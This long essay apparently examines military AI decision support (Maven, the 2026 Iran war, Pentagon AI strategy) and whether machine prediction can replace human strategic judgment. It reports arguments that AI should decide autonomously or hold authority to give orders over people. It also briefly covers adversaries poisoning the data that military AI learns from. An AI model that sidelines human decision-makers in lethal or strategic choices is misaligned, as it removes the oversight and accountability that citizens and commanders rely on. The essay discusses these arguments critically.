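# Using AI to widen strategic thinking while keeping judgment human

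## How AI came to advise on war and policy

Military decision support is software that helps people make decisions in war and in the crises before it. It sorts intelligence, marks possible targets, ranks courses of action or summarises documents, while a person keeps the formal decision. Armed forces have used such tools for decades, for instance to help air defence crews detect objects in the sky. In the past ten years or so they have added artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data, and lately language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write responses to requests. Language models have extended the software's use to the work of staff officers and policy advisers, who draft options and guess at an adversary's intentions. Supporters expect these tools to help leaders see more and choose better, while critics fear that leaders will end up approving decisions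 that the software has in effect already determined.

### Where strategy sits, and why it is hard

Soldiers sort decisions by level. At the tactical level, a unit has one specific task, and an artillery officer may have to decide whether to fire on a missile launcher now or wait until a civilian lorry has passed. The operational level joins many such tasks into a campaign. A typical choice is whether to spend the first week of an air war attacking the enemy's radars or his missile factories. Such choices are difficult because, as *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) notes, reinforcing one line of effort may bring local success but exhaust the force elsewhere, while delay preserves strength but gives away initiative. Strategy is the choice of ends, and of the ways and means to reach them against others who react. In most states, politicians make strategic decisions such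 as whether to fight at all and what result would be enough to stop.

Methods that work well at the tactical level work less well at the strategic level. A program that recognises vehicles in aerial pictures can learn from thousands of labelled examples, and its makers can check its answers against what was on the ground. No government has thousands of comparable crises to learn from, and the few it has differ in their weapons, leaders and stakes. Hochfellner mentions that at the operational level, information is limited and actors' behaviour depends on context and is hard to predict. Both problems are at least as bad for a cabinet that must guess what a foreign government will do next month.

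Unlike a storm, an opponent also wants to be misread, and one who learns which signs a system looks for can hide them or display them on purpose. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the newest form of this old practice, in which an adversary feeds synthetic images, forged documents or bulk disinformation into the data that a rival's AI systems learn from and analyse.

According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, President Trump told Axios in March 2026, less than two weeks into the American war with Iran, that the operation might end soon and that there was "practically nothing left to target". Software can establish that a target list is empty, but whether the war has achieved its purpose depends on what the purpose was, and allies, parties and ministries often disagree about that.

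### Advice, weapons and two kinds of AI

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision-support system gives its result to a person, who can ignore it. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) make this distinction and argue that public debate has focused on the weapons, although decision-support systems may have more influence. They are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the system strengthens the person's role, and they see many cases in which the system appears to weaken that role.

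The oldest decision aids follow fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. For example, a formula calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output.

Classifiers were the first learning systems used on the battlefield. A classifier sorts inputs into categories that its designers fixed in advance, such as whether a patch of a satellite image shows a vehicle. Testers can score it by counting the vehicles it found and missed. Language models, whose training material includes books, web pages and computer code, can do a much wider range of tasks. They take questions in ordinary language and can write summaries, propose courses of action or interpret an enemy's intentions. Most of these outputs can't be checked against an answer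 key. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs, which are less likely than obvious failures to put the user on guard.

### One report on its way up

Suppose a reconnaissance satellite photographs an airfield where a missile launcher has appeared since the day before. Without software, quite possibly nobody would look at the picture. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite firm Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. AI is therefore used from the first step, when a classifier scans the picture and draws a yellow box around the launcher.

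An analyst then confirms or rejects the label and looks for other evidence, such as radar returns or intercepted signals. AI brings these sources together on one map. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources for this in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the American programme, has said that before they had such tools, his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

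If the launcher looks like a lawful target, the report goes to a commander. Software can now rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, using criteria that people have set, such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A language model can also suggest what the enemy intends by moving the launcher and how to respond. This is a different kind of help because it adds the model's own interpretation.

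AI can also write briefings for senior military leaders. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* recounts an interview in which an official of the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, described two such tools. One picked out and summarised State Department cables about access to bases and airspace. The other summarised the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, which had taken four or five people hours to do. The article's only source for this is the official, whose office built the tools, and nobody outside has checked the time savings.

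A president or prime minister at the end of this chain may therefore read a summary of a summary, with software used at every step. An early mistake can persist through later stages, as when a Chinese merchant ship was nearly boarded because analysts, following an AI system, believed it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

### Maven and the twenty-person cell

The American Maven Smart System fits this description most closely. It began with Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 under Cukor to bring AI into military intelligence. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and built the current platform, which combines the map, the classifiers' detections, the ranking of weapons, the approval of strikes and the later assessment of damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in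 March 2026 that the same work had once required eight or nine separate systems, and that people had moved detections between them by hand.

Much of Maven's development took place in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many consider the earlier cell the most efficient in US military history.

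People now repeat the comparison without mentioning that one side was an exercise against practice targets and the other was a war. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, most of whom had been involved with the system, and watched one exercise in June 2023. She leaves out operational detail because the system is in service, and the passage gives no error rate for either cell. The hundred-to-one ratio compares numbers of people. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a different claim, a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately.

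Army leaders said they also hoped firing units could make a thousand good decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. That is one every 3.6 seconds across the units involved. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and points to the people who validate the AI's labels. That may be true, but the published figures measure speed and staffing, which can't establish the quality of the decisions.

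### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American part, Operation Epic Fury, became Maven's largest known test. US forces had struck more than 5,500 targets by 11 March, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, confirmed in a video that they were using advanced AI tools to sift data. He said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name any system, and what was publicly known at that point about the role of Maven and of Anthropic's language model Claude came from press reports.

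Officials have since spoken publicly about Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley at a September conference crediting it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. James Mazol, another senior official, said there that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) attributes two more figures to unnamed officials: over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and some 6 million pages of text a day. The most quoted figure, 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, comes from The Washington Post, as Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) acknowledges.

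In these statements, "helped" can mean anything from discovering a target to displaying it on a map. None of them gives the number of targets the software found first or the number of its proposals that people rejected.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Claude has powered Maven's language functions. Accounts of what Claude did in the war come from journalists. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

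### The strategy of January 2026

The demand for those terms was already policy before the dispute began. Seven weeks before the war, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He orders that "any lawful use" language be added to every contract for AI services within 180 days, and he wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. On alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

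Progress reports must cover deployment speed and the length of operational cycles, and figures on usage and "mission impact" will guide funding. Hegseth does not ask for any measure of how well people judge when using the tools, such as how often an officer overrules a tool and turns out to be right.

The memorandum starts seven projects. Most concern weapons, intelligence or office work, but Project Grant is about strategy. It is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth does not explain how to interpret the results. Deterrence has worked if it prevents an attack, but there can be many other reasons why no attack happens.

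Agent Network, another of the seven, is the most directly relevant to advice. It covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that Agent Network launched on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders "within seconds". The department adds that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

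So far most of the effort has gone to the lower levels of war. According to Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a Russian-language news story, Congress's audit office described ten AI projects in the US military and intelligence services in November 2026, and automatic target recognition was the top priority across them. The Marine Corps is also testing agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with their command. Stanley said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses and not yet good at preparing supplies for a long war. He also said that it had underestimated how long wars would last, which is a strategic error that finding targets faster does little to prevent.

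### Israel, Ukraine and China

In Gaza, Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Much of the public account comes from journalists, who first reported that operators approved Lavender's proposals within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think part of that account was wrong. They follow later reporting that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision came before any single strike, when somebody set the threshold.

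Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations, and its defence ministry has published material on this work. China, like Russia and the United States, is experimenting with AI in its command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, but it has fought no recent war that outsiders could observe. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, so a state does not need a system like Maven to start using AI for targeting. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that without privileged access it is hard to establish which technology a system contains or what part it played in a given use of force, and this applies to all these cases.

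### Widening or replacing

A commander or minister might receive four options from a system like Agent Network, including one that the staff had not thought of. The commander might ask what that option assumes about the enemy, compare it with a plan that officers drew up on their own, argue about what the campaign is meant to achieve, and perhaps reject all four. The software would then have enlarged the option set, the courses of action that decision-makers actually consider, while people still made the judgment. But if nobody had time to think of a fifth option and the commander took the top-ranked one, the software's ranking would determine, without discussion, which losses count and how much.

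An official could truthfully say that a human made the final decision in both scenes. What observable differences in the options people consider, the questions they ask and the advice they reject would show that AI had widened human strategic reasoning in the first scene and replaced it in the second?

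## What judgment is and whether prediction can replace it

Whether software has replaced a person's reasoning depends on which part of the decision it has taken over. Economists who study AI divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An AI can estimate from past weather whether rain is likely, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying one, and two people with the same forecast can reasonably decide differently.

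Prediction means using data to estimate something unknown. The unknown can be in the present, so a classifier that labels a shape under a camouflage net as a launcher is also predicting. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) define judgment as "the specification of payoffs", which means saying how good or bad each outcome would be. A fuller definition also includes deciding what matters, which question to ask and when to act.

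In everyday language, "judgment" can also mean prediction. When an intelligence agency writes that it "judges" an attack to be likely, it is making a prediction. People who argue about whether machines can have judgment therefore often misunderstand each other, because some mean good estimates and others mean values.

Intuition can produce either a prediction or a judgment. *Meat Versus Machines*, a War Room essay by Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, quotes the decision theorist Herbert Simon, who used the word for fast problem-solving by experts who can't describe their reasoning in detail. A fire officer might sense by intuition that a floor is about to collapse, which is a prediction, or a minister might recoil from a plan to bomb a port, which is a judgment.

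Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. A minister can sign an order without weighing the options, even if a junior analyst with no power to act has weighed them carefully. An official who says that a human made the final decision is talking about authority, but someone or something else may have done the judging.

### Why cheap prediction might make people matter more

The best-known argument for human judgment in this field borrows from the economics of technology. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, reason roughly as follows:

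1. AI makes prediction cheap, so organisations will do more of it.
2. When one thing gets cheaper, the things people use together with it become more valuable. For prediction, those are good data and clear judgment.
3. War is short of both, because information is unreliable and people disagree about aims.
4. Armed forces that rely more on AI will therefore depend more on people.

Easier prediction makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread makes people want more butter. An army that could once follow ten suspicious convoys and can now follow a thousand has to decide far more often whether a convoy justifies a missile strike.

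In their 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for an exception. If people can say precisely in advance which action should follow which prediction, a machine can apply that one act of judgment to any number of cases. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, for instance, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies a lot from patient to patient. Their expectations for military work depend on how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

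| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Their claim that humans matter more does not cover every job. They expect many tasks to be fully automated where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They use targeting errors as their example of the risky case. The published figures on Maven's part in the war with Iran neither confirm nor refute that warning.

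### A forecast of 0.4

Suppose that troops gather at a border and the government across it must either raise the alert or wait (a real government would have other options, such as a private warning). If it raises the alert and no attack comes, it pays C_false: reservists leave their jobs, trade suffers and the neighbour may feel threatened. If it waits and the attack comes, it pays C_miss. Let p be the chance of an attack. The expected cost of raising the alert is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Raising the alert is the cheaper choice when

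p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a missed attack does 30. The threshold for raising the alert is then a probability of 10/40, or 0.25. With a forecast of 0.4, the expected harm is 0.6 × 10 = 6 from an alert and 0.4 × 30 = 12 from waiting, so the government should raise the alert. Another government might reverse the two harms because it thinks mobilising could start the war it fears. Its threshold is 0.75. With the same forecast, the expected harm is 18 from an alert and 4 from waiting, so it should wait. Both governments have reasoned correctly from the same forecast.

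A better forecasting system wouldn't necessarily help them agree. If it moved the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, neither government would change its decision.

The formula assumes that the alert has no effect on the chance of attack, which is rarely true, since an alert can deter or provoke an opponent. It also assumes that the opponent doesn't know the threshold. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that an adversary who faces good prediction will try to change the problem. An opponent who learned that the threshold was 0.25 could hold an exercise every spring that raised the forecast to 0.3. The government would go on alert and lose 10 each time, until it stopped believing its own warnings.

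### When better forecasts make judgment matter less

The two governments disagree only when the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Both raise the alert at 0.95 and wait at 0.05. The exact weights matter less as forecasts get closer to certainty, so for any single decision better prediction can make judgment *less* valuable. This is a gap in the argument that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier to get.

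Goldfarb and Lindsay can answer in two ways. First, easy prediction creates decisions that nobody faced before, as with the thousand convoys, so the total demand for judgment may rise even if each decision needs less of it. Second, forecasts in war may stay in the middle of the range, where the weights matter. The second answer depends entirely on the claim that war is short of good data, so that claim matters more to their argument than it first seems to.

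### Learning a government's values from its choices

Software might also learn the weights. If a government has always raised the alert at forecasts of 0.3 or more and always waited at 0.2 or less, its threshold must lie between the two, so it treats a missed attack as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. A program that worked this out could raise the alert at 0.35 without asking anyone, and in a practical sense it would have learned the government's judgment. Lindsay leaves this possibility open. Georgia Tech quotes him asking when people will automate judgment, and whether some components of it can't be automated.

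The method works only if the programmers know what the government believed at the time. A cabinet that waited when its analysts put the risk at 0.4 may have dreaded a false alarm or thought the analysts were exaggerating, and its decision looks the same either way. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which draws on 2,000 national security officials, describes their intuitions as "overwhelmingly overconfident". It also reports that officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly and that the most important assessments are often classified. So for most crises the record the program needs doesn't exist, and where it does, the recorded beliefs were probably too certain.

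Learning from past choices is more promising for decisions that recur often under stable aims, such as which supply request to fill first. In those cases, it is another way of specifying judgment in advance. But suppose a new government has won an election by promising to take fewer risks of war. A program trained on the previous government's choices would apply the weights that voters had just rejected, and more data from that government would make it reproduce those weights more accurately.

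### Who chooses the question

The probability in a forecast depends on which event and time period it covers. The chance of a full invasion within 30 days might be 0.1 while the chance that troops seize any territory within 90 days is 0.4. Both numbers can be right, but a cabinet that sees only the first will stay calm. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves treat deciding what to predict as part of judgment.

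Prediction and judgment were easier to keep apart when the software consisted of classifiers whose categories the designers had fixed. When a minister asks a language model what to worry about, the model chooses the question as well as the answer, and the minister may not notice. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at Aberdeen, expects the boundary to become a continuum. Writing for CSIS, he grants that armed forces could in principle put barriers between machine prediction and human judgment, for instance through training and wargames, but he thinks cognitive bias, politicised intelligence and the race to be first will erode those barriers.

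What people call judgment also includes prediction. In *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch (2022) argues that policy prescriptions should count as predictions because they make claims about future consequences. The cost of 10 for a false alarm, for example, is partly an estimate of how much trade would stop and whether the neighbour would mobilise in return. Software may be good at such estimates, and the only question of value is how much those losses matter.

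The same confusion affects a claim in The National Interest that questions about the aims, resolve and risk tolerance of leaders such as Putin and Zelenskyy depend on values, so "only humans can provide the answers". Putin has to judge how much risk to accept, but for everyone else his risk tolerance is a fact they have to predict, and there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't predict it better than a foreign ministry.

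The distinction between prediction and judgment is still useful for analyzing a decision. But assigning predictions to the machine and judgment to the human works badly as an office rule, because almost every document that reaches a minister mixes the two.

### How well people predict wars

Goldfarb and Lindsay put strategy among the tasks with sparse data, where people have the advantage over AI. Hill and Gerras doubt both that the data are sparse and that people have the advantage. In War Room, they argue that the belief that AI needs large amounts of data is already outdated, since newer systems can handle a task after a few examples or none.

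Their stronger evidence concerns people. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical methods, many of them very crude, and found that the methods did as well or better. But Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters, nurses and pilots often make good decisions very quickly by matching the scene to one they remember. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reconciled these results by arguing that experts' intuition deserves trust when their surroundings are regular, they have practised many times, and feedback comes quickly and clearly. A firefighter sees within minutes whether the hose was in the right place, while a minister who raised the alert may never find out whether an attack was coming.

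Hill and Gerras conclude that war rarely trains expert intuition. They add that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them, while a soldier may not. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a machine also needs feedback. If nobody can tell whether an alert prevented an attack, neither a program nor a minister can learn from the result.

Forecasting tournaments can measure this. Organisers ask for the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, then score the answers once the outcome is known. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. One score means little, but an average over hundreds of questions separates good forecasters from lucky ones. *The World Is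 More Uncertain Than You Think* recounts that thousands of recruits in the Good Judgment Project made nearly a million forecasts about international politics, and that these too tended to be overconfident.

International politics is therefore regular enough that forecasting skill can be measured. AI systems can enter forecasting tournaments on the same terms as people, and if one consistently beat skilled forecasters, that would be strong evidence against the view that machines cannot make strategic predictions. The questions would have to close after the system's training data end, since otherwise the data might include the outcomes. Even then, two doubts would remain. First, tournament questions need a clear answer by a set date, which favours "will troops cross the border by June" over "what does this neighbour want". Second, an opponent has far more reason to deceive a government's warning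 system than to deceive a tournament entrant.

### A machine as strategist

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models the idea of substitution mathematically. Joshua Gans, an economist who earlier wrote a book with Goldfarb on AI as cheap prediction, asks what would follow if an AI ran a firm's strategy. He uses the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices".

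The firm faces several decisions. For each decision k there is a choice T_k that would be correct in isolation, and getting it right earns α_k. Some choices also fit together, and a fit between decisions k and l earns γ_kl. The revenue connected with decision k is

R_k = α_k · 1(d_k = T_k) + Σ γ_kl · 1(d_k fits d_l)

Here d_k is the choice actually made, the sum runs over all the other decisions, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the correct choices at the start, and people may disagree about them even when they have the same information.

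An example with invented numbers shows why a strategist is useful. A firm must choose its market and its method of production, and a different manager makes each choice. Each choice is worth 5 if it is correct in isolation, and a fit between them adds 8, but the two choices that are correct in isolation don't fit. If each manager makes the choice that is correct in isolation, the firm earns 10. If a strategist announces the market and the production manager adapts to it, the firm earns 5 + 8 = 13. The strategist adds 3 by coordinating the choices, without making either manager better at the job. Gans suggests that an AI might have an advantage in this coordinating role if its actions are transparent enough for others to rely on.

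Gans also asks how much power the AI would need. Managers tend to agree with its conclusions and follow them voluntarily when data are rich, but when data are thin and people disagree, a strategist has to be able to give orders. He calls this counterintuitive, because the AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best. The result is uncomfortable when applied to a state, because the software would need the most power over people when they had the least reason to believe it.

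Gans says that this is a thought experiment and that he assumes the AI's advantage in data-rich settings, so it can't be evidence that the advantage exists. He also takes the values α and γ as given. The strategist in his model, human or machine, estimates which choices are correct but never decides what success is worth, so the job is mostly prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms. Taking the values as given is reasonable for a firm that wants revenue. But a cabinet at war may be split over whether it is fighting for territory, an alliance or a quick end, and the model applies only after someone has settled that.

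### Whether a machine might decide more humanely

The second essay in the War College series, which War Room's *Beyond Intuition* dates to September 2024, applies the case for substitution directly to war. In it, Hill and Gerras dispute the common assumption that people working with AI will always outperform either alone. They accept for the sake of argument that people have valuable abilities that machines lack, but argue that adding a person doesn't necessarily improve the result, because the person has to work at the machine's pace.

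They compare the officer in a fast targeting process to Lucille Ball's character in *I Love Lucy*, who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up and ends up stuffing them into her hat and blouse. Officers who fall behind will approve decisions in bundles, accept recommendations without checking them, or change the system's settings without permission. In each case, human control is mostly nominal. In their view, it would be more honest to build a system that can decide by itself, and to build it well.

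They also make the moral claim that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk "may produce more compassionate choices" than a person who uses an AI built only for decision support. As evidence, they cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people who were told that an algorithm had selected job applicants saw those applicants as less human and less capable of complex thought and emotion.

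This finding is about job applicants, and it suggests that an algorithm can make people colder. It doesn't show that a machine acting alone would be kinder. That isn't enough to dismiss the claim, since a machine doesn't get tired or angry and could apply the same limit on civilian deaths to every target. But somebody has to design the machine and decide how much risk to its own side's soldiers it should accept to spare one civilian. If it then acts with more restraint than an exhausted officer would, it is carrying out a judgment that other people made earlier, in calmer conditions. That may well be an improvement, and Goldfarb and Lindsay already allow for judgment specified in advance.

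The bottleneck argument also depends on how quickly a decision is needed. It is strongest for air defence, where a delay of seconds can be fatal. A cabinet deciding whether to go to war usually has days. If it feels it has only minutes, that is often because of earlier choices about how its forces should operate.

### Clausewitz and the trained eye

People who doubt that prediction can replace judgment usually cite Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* still shapes military education. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) bases its argument on his idea of *coup d'œil*, the commander's inward eye. He described it as the "rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long reflection. It is partly talent, but officers develop it through study, experience and repeated practice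 in making their own decisions, so Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that AI will leave them too little practice.

In the terms used so far, though, discovering a truth quickly is intuitive prediction. Meehl and Kahneman give reasons to doubt this ability in conditions as irregular as war, and a machine might one day be better at it. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) uses an episode from the American Civil War to show the limits of expert intuition. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant planned to march on Vicksburg through enemy territory, cut off from his own supply lines. William Sherman, also an experienced general, predicted defeat, but Grant took the city. Hill and Blair ask what a commander should do when an AI proposes a plan that looks just as disastrous and that nobody can explain.

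The comparison is unfair to Sherman in one respect, because he could argue with Grant, and Lincoln could have dismissed Grant if the march had failed. The comparison also assumes that machines will produce plans as good as Grant's. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, which cites recent experiments with army staffs at the War College, language models are unlikely to be fit for operational and strategic planning in the near term.

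Clausewitz also argued that war is an act of policy, in which the political object is the goal and fighting is the means. So however good a machine became at identifying the decisive point on a battlefield, someone would still have to decide what political goal the battle served.

### Hunter and Bowen's denial

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command requires abduction, which machine learning cannot perform because it is inductive. Induction generalises from many cases. If 8 of 20 past build-ups ended in an attack, the chance this time is about 0.4. Abduction looks for the best explanation of a particular and perhaps surprising fact. If the troops at the border have brought blood supplies that no exercise would need, an officer may conclude that they are going to attack, even if no past case looked like this one. Hunter and Bowen say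 that no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction.

They also rely on undecidability, the mathematical result that for some problems no procedure can always produce an answer. They cite work showing that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain such problems. If that is true of a card game with fixed rules, it is hard to see how anyone could compute the right move in a war.

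But a general can't compute it either. Undecidability rules out a method that always works, for people as well as machines, but commanders and *Magic* players get by with methods that work often enough. The argument from logic has a similar weakness. Induction describes how a system was trained, and people can test whether it can then explain the blood supplies by giving it such cases. Language models now routinely offer explanations for unfamiliar facts, some good and some invented. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models in charge of decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Hunter and Bowen limited their claim to "narrow" AI and placed general AI in science fiction, so the "never" in their title depends on that boundary staying where it was in 2023.

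### What AI needs around it

Lindsay's later work gives a better reason for doubt, since it doesn't assume a fixed limit on what machines can do. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) points out that most impressive AI has come from commerce, where firms have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems and courts to enforce their contracts. Fighting tends to destroy these conditions. AI depends on the institutions around it, just as a car depends on roads, garages and petrol stations.

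Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Its supporters argued that automation was needed for speed, as supporters of military AI do now, but the surrounding conditions proved frustrating. Lindsay joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to become more bureaucratic and to use it most in settings that are already orderly.

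The war with Iran has made the joke look dated when applied to targeting. But the war fits his broader argument fairly well, because the United States had spent years developing the sensors, data agreements and exercises that Maven needs, and used Maven against an enemy who could do little to disrupt them. We don't yet know whether AI would do as well against an opponent who could blind the satellites and corrupt the data.

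Institutions affect judgment as well as data. A more accurate forecast won't improve the decisions of a leader who punishes bad news. The National Interest notes that almost everyone overestimated Russia in 2022, and attributes Russia's own intelligence failures mainly to the isolation of its leaders.

### Facts, and the right to decide

Several of these disputes are about facts, and tests could narrow them. Researchers can compare machine forecasts with human ones on new questions and check whether officers working with an AI make better decisions than the AI alone. They can also invent crises with no close precedent and compare how well people and machines explain them. A government could have a program predict its ministers' choices before they make them and count how often the predictions are right.

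Even if machines did best on every one of these tests, and a program could predict exactly what the cabinet would decide after a month of calm discussion, there would still be a reason to ask the cabinet. Voters can remove ministers who sacrifice soldiers' lives for a bad cause, and ministers who know this have to defend how much weight they gave each consideration. Johnson gives examples of such decisions in CSIS when he asks which interests a country is prepared to sacrifice its soldiers for, and when it should seek peace. A program might correctly predict what people would consent to, but that would not mean they had consented.

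Hill and Gerras could reply that if a machine would have made fewer fatal mistakes, the people who died because humans kept control never consented to that either. This objection is serious for missile defence, where nearly everyone agrees about the aim and the remaining problem is to hit the right object in time. It has much less force for the government with the forecast of 0.4, because people disagree about whether a needless mobilisation is worse than a missed attack, and they have not settled whose standard should be used to judge mistakes.

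## What it means to widen strategic thinking

A cabinet that keeps the right to decide can still choose badly because nobody in the room thought of a better course. Trying harder doesn't necessarily help. In a 1987 essay on war games, the Nobel-winning economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous the analysis, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2020).

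In defending games, Schelling granted that they motivate people, let officials try out policies they wouldn't seriously propose, and let a player mock his own government while playing a foreign leader. But he thought none of this explained why ordinary analysis couldn't, in principle, reach the same insights. A game goes further than analysis because other people make the opposing moves. When the players talk afterwards, they may learn, for example, why the other side mistrusted a statement they had meant as reassurance.

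Conversable Economist takes a different lesson from the remark, arguing that structured analysis can also bring up ideas people would have missed. Even a simple model of supply and demand makes its user go through the possible reasons why a price has changed, though such a checklist helps only with the kinds of reason its author thought to include. An AI system might help a government by filling in a list more completely or by raising something the list leaves out.

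### Options, framings and viewpoints

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), a paper on business strategy, divides strategic decisions into three parts: search, which is looking for courses of action; representation, which is the picture of the problem that decision-makers work with; and aggregation, which is combining the judgments of several people. AI could widen any of the three, and the results would be quite different depending on which one it widened.

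The government in the earlier example sees troops gathering at its border and thinks it can only raise the alert or wait. A search might add a partial alert, which calls up only the air defence crews and the people who load ammunition. Suppose the loss from this option is 3 if no attack comes and 12 if one does. With the earlier losses of 10 for a false alarm and 30 for a missed attack, the partial alert has the lowest expected loss when the chance of attack is between about 0.14 and 0.37. At the forecast of 0.4, the full alert still has a lower expected loss than the partial alert, 6 against 6.6. The government would still raise the full alert, but it would have considered one more option and would know why it had rejected it.

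All three options answer the question of how to prepare for a possible attack. A new representation, or framing, would change the question. Somebody might ask what the neighbour wants from the build-up and learn that the neighbour fears an exercise the government has planned for next month. Postponing the exercise would then become an option.

In his essay, Schelling describes the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as President Kennedy's best way to convey his intentions to the Soviet leader Khrushchev. He counts even the choice between calling it a blockade and a quarantine as part of the message. A staff that thought of the ships only as a way to stop cargo would have compared them with other ways to stop cargo, without considering what each would communicate to Khrushchev.

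Aggregation can widen strategic thinking without adding new ideas. If three advisers put the chance of attack at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, software that reports only the average gives the cabinet the 0.4 it already had. If the software shows all three estimates with the reasons for them, the cabinet may discover that only the adviser who said 0.7 has heard about the blood supplies at the front. The government already had this information, but it hadn't reached the cabinet.

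The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity along different lines in 1998. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, such as borrowing an inspection scheme from an arms treaty to calm a border crisis. Exploratory creativity finds ideas that the existing rules allow, such as the partial alert. Both usually add options. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before, which is closest to a new framing. Her scheme is about where new ideas come from, so it has no counterpart to aggregation.

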